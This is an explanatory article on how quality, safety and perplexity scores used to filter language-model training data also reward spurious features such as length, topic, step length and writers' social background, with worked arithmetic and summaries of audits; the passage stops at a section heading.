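# What data quality and safety scores measure besides quality and safety

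## What are quality and safety scores, and how can they follow the wrong feature?

Quality and safety scores are ratings that machine-learning models assign to pieces of text. Developers of large language models use them to decide which texts to keep, drop or repeat in the training data. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across trillions of tokens, most of them from the public web. The web also contains spam, broken pages, pornography and abuse, too much for people to sort by hand, so developers use another model to sort it. A quality score estimates how useful a text would be for training. A safety score, which may be a number or just a label, marks text as toxic, hateful, sexual or dangerous.

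Developers want a quality score to measure a text's usefulness for training and a safety score to measure its harmfulness. These are the scores' target properties. Models cannot observe them directly, so they rely on features of the text, some of which merely tend to accompany the target property, such as length, formal style, dialect, topic or source. A feature is a *spurious correlate* if changing it alone would change the score but not the target property. A filter that responds to spurious correlates creates a *skew*, a systematic change in what the training data contain, which may carry over into the trained model's behavior.

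Filtering can still improve a model. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) ran 416 experiments in which they varied the training data and held the training recipe fixed at each model size. They found that using a model to filter the data was a key step. For models with 7 billion parameters, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, ranged from 35% to 44% depending on the details of the filter. Developers have good reason to want that gain, but the filter's other effects still need to be worked out.

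### From web crawl to training set

Most of the raw text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that held around 250 billion web pages by late 2023. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual steps for filtering it. A language classifier drops pages in unwanted languages, and hand-written rules drop malformed ones. Teams then score the remaining pages for quality, remove duplicates and toxic text, and mix sources in chosen proportions. They freely reorder and skip steps.

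*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes in unusual detail how its team filtered web data for training. The team began with 252.6 billion documents. Blocklists of web addresses, limits on length, checks for symbols and repetition, and a language classifier cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The team applied a quality score only after these steps. One classifier sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics, another ranked the pages within each topic by quality into 20 equal tiers, and the team mixed its training set from the resulting 480 bins.

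At the company Meituan, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, put model scores earlier and let them remove pages outright:

| Step in the CuraWeb pipeline | Documents left (billions) |
|---|---|
| Raw pages | 184.9 |
| Drop exact copies | 41.4 |
| Drop blocklisted spam and adult sites | 39.1 |
| Apply hand-written rules | 34.2 |
| Apply model scores | 23.2 |
| Drop near-copies | 6.4 |

A second round of scoring then determines which of the 6.4 billion pages the model is trained on.

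Hand-written rules can also follow the wrong feature. A standard rule drops any page whose alphabetic share is below 80%, because garbled pages are full of stray symbols, but pages of mathematics are full of symbols too. The CuraWeb team lowered that limit to 26%, loosened or deleted seven other rules, and let pages on mathematics, science and code skip the rules. With these changes, 34.2 billion documents passed this step, compared with the 12.7 billion that the original rules would have kept. Anyone who reads a rule like this can see which feature it uses, which isn't possible with a model's score.

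### Five kinds of scorer

Perplexity is the exponential of a language model's average negative log probability per token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as unsure of each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Low perplexity means the text was predictable to the model. For the 2020 CCNet pipeline, Wenzek and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia and took low perplexity as a sign that a web paragraph resembled Wikipedia, according to Albalak and colleagues.

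A reference-corpus classifier learns to distinguish trusted texts, called the reference corpus, from ordinary web pages. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 used a curated web collection, books, and English Wikipedia as its reference corpus. The classifier in *Olmo 3* instead used instruction data, chatbot conversations, and answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language. These classifiers are often very simple because they have to run over billions of pages. The one that did best in the DataComp-LM comparison used words and pairs of adjacent words as its input.

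An educational-value classifier is trained to reproduce a large language model's ratings. FineWeb-Edu is the best-known dataset built this way. *EngGPT2* (2026), whose developers used the dataset, reports that FineWeb-Edu's developers had Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small model on 450,000 of those ratings. The small model scored the rest of the collection with a tiny fraction of the compute the large model would have needed. The reference it learned to match was therefore one model's ratings in response to one prompt.

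Embedding and gradient methods compare each candidate text with examples of what the model should learn. An embedding is a list of numbers that places similar texts near one another, so embedding methods can score a text by how close it is to the examples. A gradient is the change that a text would make to a model's parameters in one step of training, and a text scores high if its change points in the same direction as the change from the examples. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, classifies gradient measures under the "value" of a sample, which is its marginal contribution to the model's performance.

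Safety scores come from toxicity classifiers and guardrail models. A toxicity classifier rates text for abuse or hate. A guardrail model labels prompts and outputs safe or unsafe while a system is in use, but developers can also run the same kind of model over training text. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) uses a classifier built on BERT, a small language model, to detect content that the developers' policy prohibits, and uses separate filters for quality. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) built an educational filter and a toxicity filter for its Portuguese models from annotations by language-model judges. In CuraWeb, a single small model produces nine scores at once, including safety, writing, coherence and educational value, all learned from GPT-4o's labels. When quality and safety scores are learned from the same model's labels, biases in those labels can affect both.

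### From score to decision

Albalak and colleagues separate the function that produces a score from the mechanism that acts on it. The simplest mechanism is a fixed threshold. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that score at least 3, which leaves 1.3 trillion tokens and removes about 92% of the original dataset. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that a threshold of 2 would leave 5.4 trillion tokens, about four times as many. The developers chose 3 because it gave the best average benchmark results for a model of 1.71 billion parameters in the experiments reported in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). A filter can also apply several thresholds at once, as CuraWeb does when it drops a page that falls short on any one of writing, coherence, completeness or safety.

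Other pipelines rank documents by score and keep a fixed top fraction. Still others sample, giving documents with higher scores a better chance of being kept. GPT-3's filter kept a document whenever a random draw from a long-tailed distribution exceeded one minus its score, which deliberately let some low-scoring pages through. *Olmo 3* combines rank with repetition. In one example, it drops the bottom 40% of a topic and includes the top 5% seven times. It uses a separate repetition curve for each topic and fixes the topic shares beforehand, so a score that favours science over sport can change which sports pages the model trains on, but not the share of either topic.

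### Why a classifier picks up correlates

Reference-corpus classifiers show the mechanism most clearly, and Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, set it out for what they call classifier-based quality filtering. They turn each document into an embedding, take equal numbers of documents from the reference corpus (HQ, for high quality) and from the crawl (LQ), and fit a logistic regression that estimates how likely a document is to come from HQ. The filter keeps the top-scoring fraction of the crawl. An ideal classifier of this kind would give document x the score

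s(x) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x))

where p_HQ(x) is the probability of x in the reference corpus and p_LQ(x) its probability in the crawl. Usefulness appears nowhere in the formula. The score depends only on how much more common a document like x is in one collection than in the other, so any feature whose frequency differs between the two will move it.

Taking logarithms makes this easier to see. The log odds of the score equal the log of the ratio p_HQ(x)/p_LQ(x). If the features of a document are independent of one another within each collection, that log ratio is a plain sum:

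log [p_HQ(x)/p_LQ(x)] = (term for length) + (term for topic) + (term for formality) + …

Each term is the log of the ratio of the feature's frequency in the reference corpus to its frequency in the crawl. Suppose 40% of reference documents have footnotes and 10% of crawled pages do. Footnotes then multiply the odds by 4, and their absence multiplies the odds by 60/90, or about 0.67. A page whose other features balance out at s = 0.5 scores 0.8 with footnotes and 0.4 without them. The calculation does not measure whether the footnotes are useful for training a language model.

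Features are correlated in real text: formal pages tend to be longer and to cluster in certain topics. The terms therefore do not separate this neatly, and a trained classifier may give one feature the weight that should go to a correlated one. A better classifier would still pick up unwanted features, because the ideal one in the formula responds to *every* difference between the collections. A developer picks a reference corpus because it is good, but the score also reflects whatever else is distinctive about it.

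The formula also explains why strict filtering can make a model worse at predicting the reference texts. A high score requires a document to be unlike the crawl as well as like the reference corpus. Nait Saada and colleagues found that, with two of their reference sets, models trained on the most selective data predicted the reference texts worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl, even though stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. They interpret this to mean that the filter helps mainly by removing bad pages, and much less by finding pages that resemble the good ones. A filter that removes bad pages can still favor a feature that only correlates with quality.

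The other scorers use different formulas, but they can also follow features that merely correlate with quality or safety. A model trained to copy another model's ratings will learn whatever features the rater responded to. A toxicity classifier learns from labelled examples, so it treats any word that appears more often in the toxic ones as evidence of toxicity.

### What a small difference in scores does to the data

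A spurious correlate can matter even if it doesn't shift scores much. Suppose two groups of texts are equally large and equally useful for training. Scores in the first group are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores in the second group follow the same distribution, except that a spurious correlate alone lowers their mean to −0.5. The two distributions overlap heavily, and many texts in the second group outscore the average text in the first.

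Now keep the top 10% of the combined pool. The cutoff falls at about 1.07. The *retention rate*, the share of a group's texts that survives, is about 14.2% for the first group and 5.8% for the second, and the second group shrinks from half of the data to about 29%. Stricter filters make it worse, because the ratio between the two curves grows toward the tail:

| Share of the pool kept | Second group's share of what remains |
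|---|---|
| Everything | 50% |
| Top 50% | 40% |
| Top 10% | 29% |
| Top 1% | 20% |

FineWeb-Edu, which keeps about 8%, is near the strict end of that range. The table only illustrates the arithmetic and is not an estimate for any actual group, because real score distributions are not tidy bell curves and the gap of half a standard deviation is an assumption.

The effects of filters applied in sequence compound. Li and colleagues criticize pipelines for this when every stage uses the same quality signal. If two mild filters each use the cutoff that would keep the top half of the original pool, and both scores carry the same half-point shift but are otherwise unrelated, the second group makes up about 31% of the remaining data. That share is nearly as low as it would be after a single top-10% cut.

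### When a correlate is useful

The example assumed that the two groups were equally useful. In practice this is hard to establish, and many correlates are not spurious. A model may learn less from very short pages. Garbled text is poor training data, so a score that follows garbling is working as intended.

Topic is the most contested case. Changing a page from celebrity gossip to chemistry also changes other things about it, so the definition of a spurious correlate doesn't settle whether topic is one, and the answer depends on the developer's goal. The educational filter in *The FineWeb Datasets* raised the share of pages on education and history and lowered the share on business and entertainment. That shift is useful for a developer building a model to pass exams, but it may be a loss for one building a model to help with small-business accounts, who quite possibly never decided to make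 it. An *implicit domain mixture* is the set of proportions of topics and formats that results when a developer applies a filter without choosing those proportions deliberately. *Olmo 3* also shifted its data heavily toward science and software, but did so on purpose. It trained many small models on different mixtures, picked the proportions predicted to give the best results, and checked the choice on larger models, where the average improved although 13 of 54 tasks got worse.

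Wu finds no consensus definition of "quality" in the literature. Most studies use the word to mean correctness or cleanness, and some include diversity while others treat diversity separately. Human taste is also a poor guide. Readers may dismiss as irrelevant a feature that helps a model, or admire prose that doesn't help it. In the DataComp-LM experiments, people's quality judgments had only limited value for finding good training data.

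Nait Saada and colleagues propose a stricter standard. They argue that if one dataset is truly better than another, a model trained on it should do better even when tested on the *worse* dataset. This mostly held when they lowered the quality of documents by shuffling their tokens, but it failed for data ranked by a quality classifier. This suggests that the classifier measures something narrower than quality, closer to similarity of style or subject. However, a filter that fails this demanding standard can still produce a model that does better on the benchmarks developers care about.

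### Four ways to detect a correlate

If an auditor suspects that a quality score follows formality, the easiest way to check is a regression with controls. The auditor measures formality, length, topic and other features of many texts, then estimates how the score varies with formality when the other measures stay the same. If formal texts are also more accurate and the auditor has no measure of accuracy, the estimate for formality will include some of the effect of accuracy. Adding a quality rating from another language model as a control can hide the effect of formality, because that rating may itself follow formality.

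A comparison of known groups sorts texts by something the auditor knows independently of the score, such as who wrote them or where they appeared, and compares the groups' scores or retention rates. An audit of a replica of GPT-3's filter did this with student newspapers from richer and poorer areas. The method shows which groups score lower or lose more texts, but it cannot show that this is unwarranted, because the groups may also differ in the target property. CuraWeb's model filter, for instance, removed pages about games and online communities at well above the average rate and removed hardly any about religion. The team attributes most of the rejections to garbled text, broken sentences and noise. Pages about games and online communities may contain more of these, so the difference in removal rates may not be a response to subject matter.

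The rewriting test deals with this by changing a text's style while keeping its content fixed, to see whether the score changes. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) shows why such an intervention is necessary. An association between a feature and a label in the training data is reason to suspect that a classifier relies on the feature, but does not establish that it does. Ravuru and Srivastava studied classifiers trained on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In that dataset, the word "never" is associated with contradiction, with an odds ratio of 2.86. To test whether a classifier used a suspect feature, they had one language model remove it with a minimal edit. After a program confirmed that the feature was gone and a second language model confirmed that the meaning was unchanged, they compared the classifier's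 output before and after the edit. Of ten suspect features, BERT relied on nine and a related model, RoBERTa, relied on six after training on the same examples. In a sentiment task, the procedure found no reliance on suspect features.

Rewriting a text to change one feature usually changes others too. A model that makes a text less formal may also make it shorter, vaguer or blander, and the model that checks the meaning can miss what was lost. When a text had several suspect features, Ravuru and Srivastava removed them together by default, so some of the measured effect can't be attributed to a single feature. A change in score after rewriting shows that the scorer uses the feature, but not how many real pages fall below the cutoff because of it.

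The most thorough of the four tests is to retrain the classifier with one feature held fixed. The auditor balances the suspect feature between the reference corpus and the crawl, retrains the classifier and checks how its selection changes. Nait Saada and colleagues did this after noticing that a classifier trained on a reference set called OpenOrca favoured short texts. The auditor can then train a language model on each selection and compare the results, which makes this the only one of the four tests that measures how useful the data is for training. This takes less compute than it might seem, because small models can rank datasets much as large ones do. In *DataComp-LM*, a run at the smallest scale took 26 hours on an H100 graphics processor, against 3,700 for a standard run at 7 billion parameters, and the rankings of ten datasets at the two scales had a correlation of 0.84. At 1.4 billion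 parameters, the correlation with the large-scale ranking was 0.96.

However, balancing one feature tends to disturb others. In a collection of mostly short answers, for example, the long documents are unusual in more ways than length. Benchmark averages are also weak evidence of abilities that no benchmark covers, such as understanding a dialect. Most importantly, an auditor has to suspect the right feature before testing for it, so researchers have documented only the correlates that somebody thought to look for. Nait Saada and colleagues say that unwanted features of this kind are not easy to find.

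## What does low perplexity reward besides fluent text?

People filter by perplexity on the assumption that a language model predicts good writing more easily than bad writing, which is usually true when the bad writing is garbled. But perplexity also depends on the model's training data and on how the formula averages over tokens, and both make the score correlate with properties that have little to do with good writing.

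### Resemblance to Wikipedia

*CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux et al., 2019) established this way of scoring web pages, using a 5-gram model trained on Wikipedia for each of 48 languages. A 5-gram model estimates the probability of a token from the four tokens before it, using counts from its training text. It ignores the rest of the page, but it needs little enough compute to run over a whole crawl. The team scored a February 2019 Common Crawl snapshot and split each language into three equal parts, called head, middle and tail, with the lowest perplexity in the head. They set the cutoffs separately for each language because the raw scores aren't comparable across languages. The English model was trained on about 45 times as much text as the Gujarati one, and the team suspected that such gaps explained the differences in score distributions more than page quality did.

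Wenzek and colleagues found that the split tracked how useful the text was for training word embeddings. On analogy tests in English, embeddings trained on the head scored 77.9, compared with 74.2 for the middle and 62.0 for the tail. In Polish the scores were 65.3, 62.8 and 59.9. News articles and other well-written pages tended to fall in the head, while pages stuffed with keywords had high perplexity.

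Some valid text also ended up in the high-perplexity tail because its vocabulary was far from Wikipedia's. Wenzek and colleagues gave the examples of blog comments that read like speech and specialist forums full of jargon. They thought some of this text could be useful for particular applications, so they didn't delete anything based on the score. Dialect can have high perplexity for the same reason, and its perplexity can rise further if developers train the scoring model to avoid toxic language. Resemblance to Wikipedia is itself hard to measure, since a Wikipedia perplexity score agrees only weakly with a classifier trained to recognise Wikipedia.

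Later developers have been less cautious. *Primus* (2025), a data collection for cybersecurity models, used a 5-gram model of English Wikipedia and removed texts above a perplexity limit, although cybersecurity has plenty of the jargon that Wenzek and colleagues worried about. Its developers set the limit by hand for each source, which may have spared some of the jargon-heavy text. *Polish ModernBERT* (2026) also discards documents above a perplexity limit. For Indian languages, *BhashaKritika* (2025) set each limit at the 80th percentile of a validation set of clean text, so the limit rejects a fifth of the texts that its developers had picked for their quality. They then raised the limit for languages where they saw the filter flagging good text.

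Perplexity works best at detecting garbled text. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) used the CCNet models to find badly scanned documents, whose jumbled characters are improbable in any style of writing. After inspecting each corpus to find where scanning errors became common, it set a perplexity limit of 2,310 for one corpus and 1,500 for another. A single limit for both would have either kept garbled pages in the second or discarded readable ones in the first.

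### Length, repetition and punctuation

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, tested what affects the perplexity a pre-trained language model (PLM) assigns to text when quality barely varies. They used GPT-2-large to score 2,786 passages of 3 to 481 tokens from WikiText-2, a dataset drawn from Wikipedia articles that had passed editorial review. If perplexity measured quality, the scores should have been fairly close together.

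Passages shorter than 25 tokens mostly scored between 100 and 1,000, and perplexity fell as passages got longer, becoming fairly stable above 100 tokens. For example, when scored separately, a sentence about the emperor Nero's popular rulings had a perplexity of 77.3, and the next sentence, about his obsession with popularity, had 187.9. Scored together, they had a perplexity of 60.6. Given the sentence lengths, the second sentence's perplexity must have dropped to roughly 40 once the model had the first as context. Opening words are hard to predict because they have little context before them, and they make up more of the average in a short text.

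The team then damaged the passages on purpose by repeating the last few tokens:

| Change to each passage | Average perplexity | Passages whose perplexity rose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 412.0 | – |
| Repeat the last token once | 235.4 | 70.2% |
| Repeat the last 5 tokens once | 50.2 | 39.2% |
| Repeat the last 10 tokens once | 35.7 | 2.4% |
| Repeat the last 10 tokens 12 times | 4.8 | 0% |

A few extreme passages dominate these averages, so the last column is the better guide. One stray repeated word usually raised perplexity, as it should, but repeating a whole phrase almost always lowered it. Wang, Deng and colleagues acknowledge that some of the drop occurs because repetition also lengthens the passage.

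The CCNet models should be much less prone to this fault. GPT-2 is more capable and can use the first copy of a phrase to predict the second, but a 5-gram model uses only the previous four tokens, so it would score both copies about the same.

Punctuation also affected perplexity more than it should. Removing only the final punctuation mark, a change a reader would hardly notice, raised average perplexity from 169 to 280, with the largest changes in short passages. Leftover HTML tags lower perplexity because they are so predictable. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found that pages of machine-made nonsense can pass a perplexity filter if the tags are still in place.

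Most web articles are longer than 100 tokens, so length alone should rarely get one filtered out. Comments, short answers and forum posts are at greater risk. Averaging can also distort the scores of very long texts if they contain many hard-to-predict openings.

### Longer steps in worked solutions

Developers often train reasoning models on worked solutions written by stronger models. When they have many solutions to the same problem, they can choose those to which the model being trained already assigns the highest probability, on the theory that it will learn more easily from them. Each solution's score, s, is its average log probability per token. Perplexity is exp(−s), so the solutions with the highest s have the lowest perplexity.

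Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, examined which responses get selected by this score. They had four models (QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and gpt-oss-120b) each write five responses to 800 mathematics problems from LIMO-v2, for 16,000 responses in all. A program checked the answers, and nearly all the responses they kept were correct, so selection could do little to favor right answers over wrong ones. The team computed probabilities with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They then selected five responses per problem using each of four measures separately: average log probability, perplexity, the model's average uncertainty about the next token, and a "local" log probability computed when the model sees only the problem and the few steps before the current one.

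All four selectors preferred responses with longer steps, meaning more tokens per sentence of reasoning. The cause was the first token of each step. A new step can go in many directions, so its first token is hard to predict even when the rest follows easily. The paper's examples show the pattern:

| Opening of the step | Tokens in step | Log probability of first token | Average over step |
|---|---|---|---|
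| "But again, only some cases…" | 8 | −6.69 | −2.15 |
| "Wait, but if θ = 120…" | 13 | −6.32 | −1.86 |
| "Wait, hold on, in triangle ABC…" | 58 | −6.68 | −0.41 |
| "But again, the problem is asking…" | 67 | −5.48 | −0.41 |

The arithmetic is easier to follow with round numbers. Suppose the first token of every step has a log probability of −6, about one chance in 400, and every other token has −0.4, about two chances in three. Then:

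8-token step: (−6 + 7 × −0.4) / 8 = −1.10

60-token step: (−6 + 59 × −0.4) / 60 ≈ −0.49

The long step scores much better, although its tokens are no more predictable to the model than the short step's at the same positions. For a whole response, the average is −0.4 − 5.6 × (number of steps / number of tokens). Under these assumptions, a writer could raise the score just by joining short sentences.

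A similar problem occurs in recommender systems that use language models to generate product titles. Adding up log probabilities favours short titles, because every extra token lowers the total. Developers often divide by length to fix this, but *LBR* (2026) reports that this can favour long titles instead, because it treats every token as equally informative even though some are almost certain given the tokens before them.

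### Two ways to correct for step length

Wang, Miao and colleagues propose two corrections, the simpler of which leaves the first token of each step out of the average. In the round-number example, both steps then score −0.4 and the difference disappears, but in the paper's real examples it only shrinks. Without their first tokens, the 8-token step averages about −1.51 and the 67-token step about −0.33, so roughly two thirds of the original gap remains. The short step's second token, at −4.38, was also hard to predict, so the difficulty at the start of a step is evidently not limited to the first token. The team leaves open whether deeper confounders exist.

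The other correction keeps the first tokens but removes the effect of how many there are. It fits a regression across all the responses:

s = β₁ · (average over first tokens) + β₂ · (average over other tokens) + γ · (share of first tokens) + error

The corrected score is s minus γ times the share of first tokens. On the LIMO-v2 responses, γ was −0.680, so before the correction, a 0.05 higher share of first tokens lowered a response's score as much as
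making each token about 3.3% less probable. The fitted β₁ was 0.066 and β₂ was 0.944. First tokens still count in the corrected score, but their weight is small and fixed, so it no longer grows when a writer uses more and shorter steps.

To see whether this mattered for training, the team fine-tuned four Qwen models on the different selections, using LIMO-v2 and a larger set of 10,000 problems, and tested them on competition mathematics. Dropping first tokens beat the local log probability method by an average of 6.28 percentage points across models and problem sets, and the regression beat it by 9.08. The regression's gain was 12.1 points on LIMO-v2 and 6.1 points on the larger set.

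A comparison with random choice is more telling. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on 4,000 LIMO-v2 responses:

| How the responses were chosen | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average log probability | 15.8% | 59.4% |
| Highest local log probability | 20.8% | 71.6% |
| At random, evenly from the four source models | 24.2% | 73.2% |
| Longest responses | 26.7% | 77.8% |
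| Regression-corrected log probability | 30.8% | 80.0% |

For this model, both uncorrected selectors did worse than no selection. Step length may not be the only cause. DeepSeek's responses had longer steps and higher scores than those from the other sources, so the uncorrected selectors drew heavily on DeepSeek, and the lack of variety could have hurt the results. Lack of variety can't explain the whole result, though, because the corrected score also beat the even random mix by nearly 7 points on each test.

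Within each source model, longer responses had higher average log probability, because the scoring model grew more confident towards the end. Across all sources, however, the selected responses were shorter, averaging about 9,800 tokens against about 15,400 for the rejected ones. This happened because the selectors favoured the source with long steps strongly enough to outweigh the effect of total length, so an auditor who compared only total lengths would wrongly conclude that the score rewards brevity. When the team added total length to the regression, its contribution was about a hundredth of the size of the step-length term, and correcting for it made the trained models slightly worse.

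### Perplexity filters in pretraining

Perplexity has a better record in pretraining, where the pool contains far more junk than a set of checked mathematics solutions. Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) make the main case for it in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, where they used a small model with 125 million parameters to choose training data for one with 3 billion. In the conference version, Ankner and colleagues (2025) report gains of up to 2.04 points on downstream tasks, and up to 1.45 times fewer training steps to match the unfiltered baseline.

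Filters that work in pretraining often don't keep the text with the lowest perplexity. *When Less is More* (2023) compared keeping the bottom, middle and top of the perplexity ranking, and the bottom, which has the lowest perplexity, did worse than the other two. Keeping the middle 30% or 50% worked well when the scoring model was large. *SynthCoder* (2025), which describes a code-completion model, cut 5% of examples from each end of the ranking, on the grounds that the model has already mastered the most predictable examples and that the least predictable contain more errors. The repetition tests suggest that repeated boilerplate would also end up at the bottom of the ranking, which is another reason to distrust the text there.

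Keeping only the samples with mid-range perplexity doesn't always help either. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compared the perplexity of code samples with estimates of how much each sample influenced performance on particular tasks. On one set of Java problems, influence fell and then rose as perplexity increased, so the middle would be the worst part to keep. On a data-science benchmark, influence rose and then fell, and on a set of basic Python problems it rose steadily. All the differences were small, and the study concluded that perplexity was ineffective at finding the influential samples.

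In *Which Long Documents Matter?*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at Tencent ran a controlled test of ways to select documents of at least 128,000 tokens, which developers use to teach models to handle long inputs. They continued training a 3-billion-parameter model on 6 billion tokens chosen by each method, three times per method. Random sampling scored 78.03 on RULER, a long-input benchmark. Keeping the middle 40% of documents by perplexity scored 77.25, and keeping the 40% with the highest perplexity scored 75.43. They did not test keeping the documents with the lowest perplexity.

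A different use of the same probabilities did help. Jia and colleagues counted the tokens that became much easier to predict when the model was given text from far back in the document instead of only the previous 4,096 tokens. Selecting documents with many such tokens raised the RULER score to 81.31. Comparing two predictions of the same token cancels much of what makes text easy or hard to predict in general, such as common words and stock phrases, and leaves the effect of distant context. The gain remained when the team restored the original proportions of books, papers and web pages.

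### Word frequencies as an alternative

If perplexity filters help mainly by removing junk, something simpler might do the same job. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, dispensed with the scoring model and counted how often each token occurs in the corpus. They call this frequency the token's prior, its probability before any context. For each document d they computed two numbers:

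μ(d) = average of log p(token)

σ(d) = standard deviation of p(token)

Ordinary prose mixes very common words such as "the" and "is" with rarer words that carry the content, in fairly stable proportions. A page of symbols or blank lines has an unusual μ, and a bare list of nouns tends to have an unusual σ. The filter removes documents that lie far from the median on either measure. Neither measure depends on word order, so the filter does not measure fluency. A page with its words shuffled would get the same score.

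Seo and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on half of a 6-billion-token sample of Dolma, a mostly English corpus, choosing the half in different ways. They tested the models on 20 benchmarks, with scores rescaled so that guessing earns zero:

| Filter | Average score | Symbolic problems | Filtering time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond Dolma's own cleaning | 5.78 | 13.22 | – |
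| Perplexity, keeping the middle | 8.22 | 7.91 | 216 GPU hours |
| Word frequency | 9.20 | 11.13 | 0.25 hours |

These scores are low, as is normal for small models with little training, so a gap of one point is modest evidence. But the frequency filter also scored higher with a smaller model, 6.65 to 5.26. It ignores word order yet can match or beat the perplexity filter, which suggests that the perplexity filter's usefulness did not come from recognising good prose. This fits the view of Nait Saada and colleagues that quality filters help mostly by removing bad pages.

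Perplexity filtering hurt performance on symbolic tasks. On a test of matching brackets, the unfiltered model scored 13.0, the frequency-filtered model 11.5 and the perplexity-filtered model 0.6. Code made up only about 13% of Dolma, and Seo and colleagues conclude that the perplexity filter failed to preserve small but useful kinds of data. When they repeated the experiment on a corpus consisting mostly of code, the perplexity filter instead raised the larger model's average on symbolic tasks from 9.51 to 11.21. This is consistent with the filter having removed code from Dolma because code was unusual there.

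Word frequencies have the same weakness in a milder form. When Seo and colleagues added Chinese Wikipedia text to the English corpus at 1% of its size, the μ measure marked nearly all of it as an outlier. Above 20%, it marked Chinese text about as often as random selection would. They consider this an advantage because a model can't learn a language from a handful of pages, but a developer who plans to add more Chinese data later might disagree.

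Seo and colleagues also tested whether the filter would throw out technical writing. They inserted invented rare terms into ordinary 512-token passages. With up to six insertions, every passage stayed in the middle half of the ranking. Eight insertions pushed out 9% of the passages, and nine pushed out 33%. They consider this a safe margin because the title of a Wikipedia article appears only about once in a passage of that length. But specialist texts usually contain several unusual terms, and the test passages all started near the centre of the distribution, where jargon-heavy forum posts are unlikely to be.

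## Whose writing do reference-based classifiers prefer?

A classifier that learns to recognise Wikipedia, books and news should give higher scores to people who write like encyclopaedists, authors and journalists. Two audits tested this by scoring texts whose writers could be linked to a neighbourhood, occupation or country. Both used the same replica of GPT-3's filter, but their results seem to conflict. School newspapers from richer areas got higher scores, but a country's wealth had no clear effect on its websites' scores.

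### High school newspapers

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's filter from its published description, as a logistic regression on words and pairs of adjacent words. They trained it to distinguish reference text from 240 million words of ordinary web crawl. The reference text consisted of 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a large collection of e-books, and OpenWebText, which copies the pages that popular Reddit posts link to. On new text, the classifier told the two apart 91.7% of the time. OpenWebText draws heavily on mainstream news. 1% of its sites supply 75% of its documents, and the BBC and the Guardian supply the most.

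The team wanted texts of a single kind by writers from different backgrounds. US high school newspapers suited this because each school has a known address. They collected papers that used one common website template and kept 910,000 articles from 2010 to 2019, written at 1,410 high schools across every state. They then averaged the scores for each school and fitted a regression to the 968 schools with usable official data. Here are its significant coefficients, converted to a 100-point scale:

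| Difference between two otherwise similar schools | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| County population all urban instead of all rural | +6.9 |
| All local adults have degrees instead of none | +5.9 |
| Public instead of private | +1.5 |
| Local homes worth twice as much | +1.0 |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 |

Each effect is modest, but they tend to occur together. One school might have 2,000 students and be in a fully urban county, where 70% of local adults have degrees and the median home costs $800,000. Another might have 500 students and be in a county that is 80% rural, where 20% of local adults have degrees and the median home costs $100,000. The coefficients predict a gap of about 13 points between them, of which 5.5 come from the difference in rural population and about 3 each from education and home values.

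The regression explains only 14% of the variation between schools, so a newspaper's score depends mostly on other things. It also can't cleanly separate wealth from factors correlated with it. When the team added the county's 2016 Republican vote share, home values and rural population were no longer significant. When they instead added each school's racial makeup, home values again lost significance, and the shares of Black and Hispanic students had no significant effect. School size, adult education and public status remained significant in both versions.

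Subject matter may account for part of the gap. In a regression on 10,000 opinion pieces, articles about elections scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and those about sport 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and first- or second-person pronouns subtracted 5. The regression on schools included neither topic nor length. If the figures for opinion pieces hold for other articles, a school that switched a tenth of its articles from food to elections would gain about 3.5 points, more than the school regression associates with an eightfold rise in home values. Wealthy urban schools may publish more politics, or longer articles. The filter would still disadvantage poorer rural schools, but a developer would need a different remedy than if the cause were the students' style.

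### Factual accuracy, essays and prizes

Newspapers at better-funded schools might simply be better written. Gururangan and colleagues had no independent rating of the school articles, so they checked the classifier against human judgments of other texts.

They first scored 9,900 news articles from outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable. The distributions of the two sets of scores did not differ significantly. One article claiming that the German government was starving unvaccinated people to death scored 0.93 out of 1.

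On 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, the classifier's scores correlated only weakly (0.12) with the examiners' grades. The scores depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are averaged 0.74, while essays on whether students should learn ideas or facts averaged 0.04. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored below Pulitzer-winning fiction and non-fiction, and also below a collection of self-published novels.

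Developers could fairly reply that they built the filter to find useful training text, not truth or literary merit. These comparisons still undermine the name "quality", and the essay results are hard to explain unless the classifier responds strongly to topic. But the team trained no language models, so the study doesn't show whether the low-scoring texts would have been useful for training. The team concludes that choosing any reference corpus commits a developer to a view about whose language is better, and that no corpus is truly general-purpose.

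### Ten filters on 10.3 million websites

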